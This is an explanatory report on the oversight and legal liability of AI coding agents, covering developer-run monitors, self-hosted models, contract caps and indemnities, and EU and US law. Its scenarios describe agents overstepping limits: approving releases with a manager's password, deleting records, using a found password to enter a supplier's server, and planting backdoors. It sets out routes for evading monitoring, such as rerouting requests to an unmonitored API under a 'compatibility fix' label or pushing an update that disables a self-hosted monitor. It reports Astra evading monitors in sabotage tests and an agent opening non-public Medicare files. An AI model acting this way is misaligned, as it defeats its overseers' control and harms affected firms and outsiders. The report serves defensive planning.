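All of these safeguards come with OpenAI's own products. If the firm builds an agent on the API and connects it to its own tools, its engineers have to write the equivalent controls, including the list of approved sites and the human approval step.

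### What the developer cannot know

The agent could use the same command to delete 40,000 customer records for very different reasons. The customers may have closed their accounts, and the firm had promised to erase their data. The engineer may have meant a test database but named the wrong one. Or the agent may have removed the records because they were slowing its task down.

OpenAI's monitor can read the conversation, the model's reasoning and the agent's tool calls. It can't look up the firm's data retention rules or this week's ban on releases, or check whether the engineer has the authority to order a deletion. The agent's access to a system also doesn't show that its actions there are authorized. The agent had permission to use the deployment pipeline when it approved its own release with the manager's password, but the firm's rules required the manager to decide.

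OpenAI accepts this limit. It tells customers that a flag doesn't establish that the agent went against its instructions, and asks them to compare the agent's actions with the work they intended. This division of labour is right only if someone at the customer's firm makes the comparison.

A trial at Snowflake, a data company, illustrates the problem. Snowflake built its own monitor, which it plans to offer to customers, and ran it on about 6,000 sessions by staff whose job was to attack systems with permission. The monitor initially found potentially risky activity by every one of them, but it issued no alerts once it took account of what each person was authorised to test. A developer without the list of authorised targets would have had to choose between accusing all of these employees and ignoring them. Snowflake has an interest in promoting the monitor, and the trial doesn't show how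 many real problems it would miss.

The firm can reduce the gap by writing its rules into the agent's instructions, such as "never delete customer records" or "only the release manager may approve a release". The monitor can then read the rules and check the agent's actions against them. Clear limits also sharply reduced Astra's attacks on outsiders in UK AISI's tests. But the firm can't write down every rule its staff know, and an adversarial model can use the written rules to work out what the monitor will look for.

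A rule that a machine can enforce is better built into the system. If the release server accepts approvals only from the manager's own security key, OpenAI doesn't need to know who the manager is.

### What the firm cannot see

OpenAI's monitor reads Astra's reasoning, but the alert from the API contains only a category and a short description. Customers of hosted models generally see at most a summary of the reasoning. If the agent used the manager's password, its full reasoning might show that it had recognised the rule and decided to ignore it, but the firm would have to judge from the agent's actions and any explanation it gave.

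The monitor's rules are also mostly hidden. OpenAI describes the kinds of action that cause concern, but not how suspicious an action must be to trigger an alert or how often the monitor is wrong. Some of this secrecy is justified, because an attacker who knew the exact rules could stay just below the threshold. Publishing error rates would reveal much less. If the monitor missed 5% of harmful actions, the company deploying the agent might leave routine database work to it, but at 50% the company would want an engineer to approve every change.

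The firm learns little about other customers' incidents either. If Astra had deleted data at ten other companies with the same setup, the firm would want to be warned, but the alerts that OpenAI describes concern only the customer's own traffic. The new privacy schemes may make this worse. If OpenAI sees only that an alert was severe and involved destruction, it can count such alerts but can't find out what went wrong unless the customer shares the details, and a customer that had just lost a database would have reasons not to share them.

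Published information fills only part of the gap. The *2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) used public documents and correspondence with companies to record what the makers of 30 prominent agents disclose about design, capabilities and safety. It had eight safety entries for each agent and found no public information for 135 of the 240 (56%).

The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that just four of the 30 agents had formal safety and evaluation documents about the agent itself. A vendor that built a coding agent on Astra might refer the software firm to OpenAI's long report on the model. That report would be useful, but the firm couldn't learn from it whether the vendor's agent asks before deleting a file, or whether the vendor had connected the agent to the interface that OpenAI monitors.

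The companies had four weeks to correct their entries. According to the AI Agent Index, 23% had responded by publication, and only four of the 30 gave substantive comments. A company may have safeguards it hasn't disclosed publicly, and a vendor may tell a paying customer more under a confidentiality agreement. The survey also predates Astra's monitoring and the publication of error rates for Claude Code's auto mode, so the largest developers now disclose more than it recorded. No newer edition was known as of early December 2026.

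The survey found that agents built for businesses tend to become more autonomous between design and deployment. Someone directs the agent closely while building it, but once deployed it runs with much less supervision. A firm that watched a vendor's demonstration could therefore overestimate how often a person would be able to stop the agent at work.

### The same agent through the API and on the firm's own servers

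If the firm built its own coding agent, it could use Astra through the API or download a model. Either way, it would give the agent access to the repositories and the deployment pipeline.

| | Astra through the API | A downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| The firm receives | Trained behaviour, misuse classifiers, account enforcement, and misalignment monitoring on covered requests | Trained behaviour, and access to the model's full reasoning and internal activity |
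| The firm must add | Narrow permissions, a sandbox, approvals, its own logs, and people to answer alerts | The same, plus a misuse classifier, a misalignment monitor and control over who can use the model |
| Still uncovered if the model is adversarial | Well-hidden flaws, harm that is complete before the monitor reacts, and sabotage that the monitor misses | The same, plus anything that gets past the firm's own monitor, with no developer's monitor behind it |

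With Astra, the firm would first choose the Responses API with one of the three methods that let OpenAI stop a conversation. It would then set up a server to receive alerts and decide who answers them at night. OpenAI can run some tools in containers it hosts, but the firm's deployment tools must reach the firm's own servers, so the firm needs its own sandbox and permissions for those tools.

The company also needs its own logs. OpenAI by default stores responses from this API for at least 30 days, which helps if the company discovers a problem within a few weeks, but it deletes a hosted container's files when the container expires. If an engineer finds a backdoor three months after the agent planted it, she will need the company's records to work out what else the agent did that day.

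If the agent approves a release with the manager's password, the new code may already be live when OpenAI's alert arrives. The firm needs to be able to undo the release, but a server that refuses the approval would be better.

A company could also lose access to the model its agent uses. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, written for GPT-5 and later models, says that a company whose requests repeatedly look dangerous gets a warning by email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI can cut off the company's access to the model. The company can label requests by user so that OpenAI blocks one person instead, but OpenAI says it can't currently unblock a label. A company that relies on the agent to ship its software therefore needs a way to work without it.

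If Astra were adversarial, the firm's biggest worry would be a hidden flaw in the login code. OpenAI found that Astra can sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors during certain sabotage tasks when testers tell it to try, though this doesn't show that Astra is inclined to do so. OpenAI hasn't seen Astra hide messages in its written reasoning, and it thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

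The firm could add a second monitor that reads the record of each finished task. If the agent does 500 tasks a week and each record is 100,000 tokens long (a guess), the monitor would have to read 50 million tokens a week. At Astra's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, that would cost about $500 a week, plus a little for its written verdicts. Using Astra to check Astra would also be untrusted monitoring, so the firm might prefer a weaker model that it has more reason to trust, which would probably cost less too.

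An adversarial coding agent could also escape the monitor by changing the program that sends the firm's requests to OpenAI, if it has access to that code. It could switch the program to Chat Completions, which the monitoring doesn't cover, and describe the change as a compatibility fix. The firm should keep the program in a repository that the agent can't write to.

The downloaded model has advantages. The firm can read all of the model's written reasoning and examine its internal activity, which OpenAI doesn't let Astra customers do. It can also keep one version for as long as it likes, so the results of red-teaming its safeguards against that version won't become outdated because a developer replaced the model. No developer can suspend the firm's access, and the firm's code never leaves its servers.

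When a company runs a downloaded model, nobody outside the company monitors how it is used. If an employee asks the model for malware, the model's own refusal is the only release safeguard left, and the employee may be able to remove it with a small amount of further training. The company might also weaken it by accident while training the model on company code. The company can install a public classifier such as ShieldGemma and a code scanner such as CodeShield, but it would also have to build or buy a misalignment monitor and measure that monitor's error rates.

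Access to a model's internal activity is valuable to a research team that knows how to build a detector from it. Most software firms don't have the staff to do this well, and the access alone gives them little protection. For such a firm, a monitored API is probably the safer choice unless the agent does low-risk work or the firm can't send its data to an outside provider.

An adversarial downloaded model would also have easier access to its own safeguards. OpenAI runs its monitor on OpenAI's computers, where the firm's agent has no account. If the firm hosts everything itself, the model, the monitor and the logs may all be on servers that the deployment pipeline can change. The agent, which can use the pipeline, could then release an update that switches the monitor off. To prevent this, the firm would have to put the monitor and the logs on separate machines, under accounts that neither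 the agent nor the pipeline can use, before letting the agent deploy anything.

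## Who answers when an agent acts without authorisation

Suppose the software firm's agent finds an old password while fixing a bug, uses it to enter a supplier's server and deletes the supplier's order records. Nobody at the firm asked for this. The supplier wants compensation from the firm, and the firm thinks the developer should pay.

Under the standard contracts, the firm will probably bear most of the cost. European and American laws put some duties on developers but would do little to help it get its money back.

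### Responsibility under the contracts

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, cover its always-on agents, dots, and "related agentic features". Customers decide the agents' access, authority and instructions, and are "responsible for actions they take and content they share on your behalf". Customers must also supervise the agents in a way that suits the task and its possible consequences. If an agent buys something by mistake, the customer must take it up with the bank or payment provider.

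The section doesn't distinguish between an action the customer requested and one the model initiated. A customer could argue that an agent that ignores its instructions isn't acting on the customer's behalf. This is reasonable, but OpenAI could reply that the customer chose what the agent could access.

The firm would also face a broader clause in OpenAI's Services Agreement for businesses, whose May 2025 version makes the customer responsible for all activities under its account. OpenAI's version for US government buyers, approved in April 2026, has the same clause. The clause seems to make the firm responsible for anything an agent does on its account, whatever led the agent to act.

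Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* also make the customer responsible for all activity under its account, but have no clause on agents' actions. The customer must judge whether the model's output suits its purpose and whether a person should review it first. Anthropic's consumer terms are more explicit, and make the user responsible for all inputs "and all Actions".

As of August 2026, Microsoft's terms for online services make the customer responsible for the design, development and use of any agent it creates with Microsoft's AI services. The terms don't distinguish between acts that were requested and acts the model took on its own. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026) records that on 15 November the company clarified how this part of the terms treats output content and third-party examples.

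Google Cloud extended its usage restrictions to "AI Agents" in October 2026, according to ConductAtlas. For example, customers may not use agents for high-risk activities or cryptocurrency mining without approval. Like most of the usage policies, these rules govern what people do with an agent.

There is a good case for making the customer responsible. The customer decides whether the agent can reach the deployment pipeline, and the developer often can't tell an authorised deletion from an unauthorised one. If developers paid for every accident, some customers would be less careful about permissions.

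But the firm can't retrain the model, and it sees at most a summary of the model's reasoning. If a model tends to use passwords it finds, the developer can fix this once for everybody, while each customer can only defend against it separately. The contracts give the developer little financial reason to fix it, although the developer would still want to protect its reputation.

### Caps and indemnities

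A liability cap limits what one party can recover from the other. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other party's costs when an outsider makes a claim. The table compares OpenAI's 2025 business agreement with Anthropic's current terms.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| General cap | The customer's payments over the previous 12 months | The customer's payments over the previous 12 months |
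| Excluded losses | Indirect losses, including lost profits | Indirect losses, including lost profits and lost data |
| Main exceptions to the cap | Gross negligence, wilful misconduct and indemnities | Indemnities |
| Outsiders' claims the developer covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| Outsiders' claims the customer covers | Use that breaks the agreement, the customer's own applications, and customer content | The customer's inputs, and use that breaks the usage policy or certain other terms |
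| Beta products | No liability | The lesser of $1,000 and the previous 12 months' payments |

ConductAtlas dates OpenAI's current agreement to 1 January 2026 and reports the same 12-month cap.

Suppose the firm pays OpenAI $60,000 a year and the agent wipes the firm's own customer database. Restoring it costs $300,000, and the firm loses $500,000 in profits while its product is down. Even if the firm proves that OpenAI broke the contract, it normally cannot recover the lost profits, and the cap limits the rest to $60,000. The firm would recover at most 7.5% of its $800,000 loss, unless it could show something as serious as gross negligence.

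It would be hard to prove that OpenAI broke the contract. OpenAI promises that its services will match their documentation in all material respects, whereas Anthropic provides its services "as is". But OpenAI's documentation warns that the monitor may react too late, so a deletion that finished before the alert arrived would be consistent with the documentation.

The case of the supplier's server could be worse for the firm. If the firm built its agent on OpenAI's API, the agent is one of the firm's own applications. If the supplier sued OpenAI, the firm would have to cover OpenAI's costs and any damages. The cap doesn't apply to indemnities, so the firm could owe far more than a year's fees.

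Under Anthropic's terms, much depends on whether the agent's act counts as the customer's violation of the usage policy. Since the policy makes customers responsible for their agents' compliance, Anthropic could argue that an intrusion nobody requested still counts. The customer might answer that the indemnity doesn't apply to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's own breach of contract or violation of law, but it would then have to prove such a breach or violation.

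Microsoft shifts the most liability to the customer when a failure of its service could cause death, serious injury, or physical or environmental damage. The customer must cover Microsoft's costs from any resulting claim, without limit, even if the claim is that Microsoft was negligent. This is unlikely to affect the software firm, but it could affect a factory that lets an agent control its machinery.

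Beta products carry the least protection. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit liability for them to $1,000 and exclude any indemnity. A firm that relied on Anthropic's new monitoring scheme while it was in beta could probably claim very little if the scheme missed an incident.

Some buyers get better terms. OpenAI's terms for the US government leave out the customer's indemnity and lift the liability cap for injury or death caused by OpenAI's negligence. A small software firm has much less bargaining power, but it could at least ask for the indemnity to exclude acts that the firm's instructions had forbidden.

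Developers already accept some risks that come from their models. Google Cloud covers customers against intellectual property claims over both its models' output and the data it used to train them, and lists Gemini Enterprise among the services with extra cover. Microsoft offers similar protection for output on several conditions, including that the customer hasn't disabled or evaded the content filters.

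A developer could offer the same kind of deal for unauthorised acts. It might cover the supplier's loss if the firm had kept the sandbox, the approvals and the misalignment monitoring switched on. Both sides would have a reason to prevent the harm. Developers might reasonably hesitate, because one flaw in a popular model could produce thousands of claims in the same week. It is also often hard to show whether the user or the model initiated an act. The firm's logs would be the main evidence, so the developer would probably require them.

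Courts may be slow to clarify any of this, because OpenAI and Anthropic both send disputes with business customers to arbitration, which is usually private. The next customer with the same problem may therefore never hear of a ruling on an earlier customer's agent. The supplier hasn't signed either contract, so it can still go to court, where general law decides whom it can sue.

### Deployers' duties under the EU AI Act

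Most of the EU AI Act's duties for deployers apply to those who use "high-risk" systems, such as software that selects job applicants or assesses whether someone should get a loan. These deployers must follow the provider's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it. They must monitor the system and keep any logs they control for at least six months. If they identify a serious incident, they must inform the provider and the authorities.

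These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

The firm's coding agent probably isn't high-risk, because ordinary software development isn't on the Act's list. Classification depends mainly on a system's purpose and little on how much access it has. The high-risk duties can therefore apply to a simple program that ranks job applications but can't change any files, and not to an agent that could delete the firm's repositories. The firm would still do well to keep logs and assign competent overseers.

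A company can also take on heavier duties without intending to. If it adapted a general-purpose agent to screen its job applicants, it could become the provider of a high-risk system and would then have to meet the provider's requirements on risk management, testing and documentation as well.

### The code of practice for model developers

Developers of general-purpose models have their own duties under the Act, and the EU's voluntary code of practice describes how to meet them. Under the code, developers of the most capable models should assess the risk of loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. They should also decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, use safeguards to stay within it, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

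This is much closer to the concerns of AI control than the rules for deployers are. It could also help the firm indirectly, because a developer that looks for signs of deception may find the problem and correct it before release. But the code is about very large-scale risks, and the AI Office receives the incident reports. The Act does require developers to give technical documentation to companies that build systems on their models. With good documentation, the firm can learn about a model's limits, but it still has to build its own sandbox.

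### Claims for defective software

The new EU Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after that date. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the damage if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove.

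Only individuals can claim under the directive, and they can seek compensation for death or injury, for damage to property unless they used it exclusively for work, and for the destruction or corruption of data they didn't use professionally. The directive therefore gives the firm no claim for its wiped database and the supplier no claim for its order records.

The firm may even be the one that has to pay. Suppose it sells a photo storage app, and its agent adds a flaw to the login code that lets an intruder erase customers' family pictures. Those customers can claim against the firm because it is the app's manufacturer. It is no defence in itself that an AI model wrote the faulty code, and the firm can't use its terms of service to exclude this liability. If the intruder only copied the pictures, the customers would probably need data protection law, because copying doesn't destroy or corrupt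 anything.

The developer's liability is less clear. The directive also covers makers of defective components, so a developer could be liable if its model ran inside the app and the model's defect caused the damage. But a coding agent that wrote the app isn't obviously a component of it, just as a drill isn't part of the table it helped build. The firm might have to compensate its customers and then try to recover the money from the developer under a contract with a 12-month cap.

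### California and Illinois

California's SB 53, under which the Midas Project complained about GPT-5.3-Codex, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, to publish a report when they release a new model, and to send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law also protects employees who report such risks.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Such incidents include loss of control that causes death or injury. The rule also addresses adversarial models unusually directly, by covering cases where a model, outside a test, deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

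The threshold is very high for the firm's purposes. Using a borrowed password would fall far short of it, and wiping a database almost certainly would too. The law also doesn't require the developer to warn other customers about an incident it has reported.

Illinois's SB 315 likewise places its requirements on developers. Neither law by itself gives deployers any control measures. A deployer can use published frameworks to compare developers, but it still has to set the agent's permissions and deal with the other technical gaps that developers leave to their customers.

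### The Medicare portal and late notice

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August. The Australian government heard on 10 September, at least ten weeks after the agent opened the files and 10 to 40 days after OpenAI found out.

Legal deadlines wouldn't have shortened the longer part of the delay, which came before the developer discovered the incident. Under a rule like California's, the 15 days start only at discovery, so a developer that takes two months to notice an incident can still report it on time. Better monitoring would shorten the time to discovery. A notification deadline could shorten the rest of the delay if it covered incidents of this size.

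OpenAI was both the developer and the deployer of the agent, so it had no customer to consult and no contract to interpret before it warned the government. Prompt notice should be easiest under this arrangement.

If the software firm had been running the agent, the warning could have failed in more ways. OpenAI might have sent the firm an alert labelled only "data access", which the engineer on call could have dismissed as routine. Under OpenAI's new privacy scheme, OpenAI's staff wouldn't have seen which files the agent had opened. Each company could have assumed that the other would contact the government.

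The contracts do little to settle who is responsible. OpenAI requires customers to report unauthorised access to their accounts promptly, and Anthropic asks to be told about compromised accounts. Both clauses cover break-ins to the customer's account, not cases where the customer's own agent enters someone else's system.

Before it deploys the agent, the firm should decide who will warn an affected outsider and how quickly, and try to get the developer to agree in writing to share what it knows. The firm could set a limit of 24 hours from the first credible alert, even if nobody yet knows why the agent acted, because the outsider needs to change its passwords and check its files in any case.
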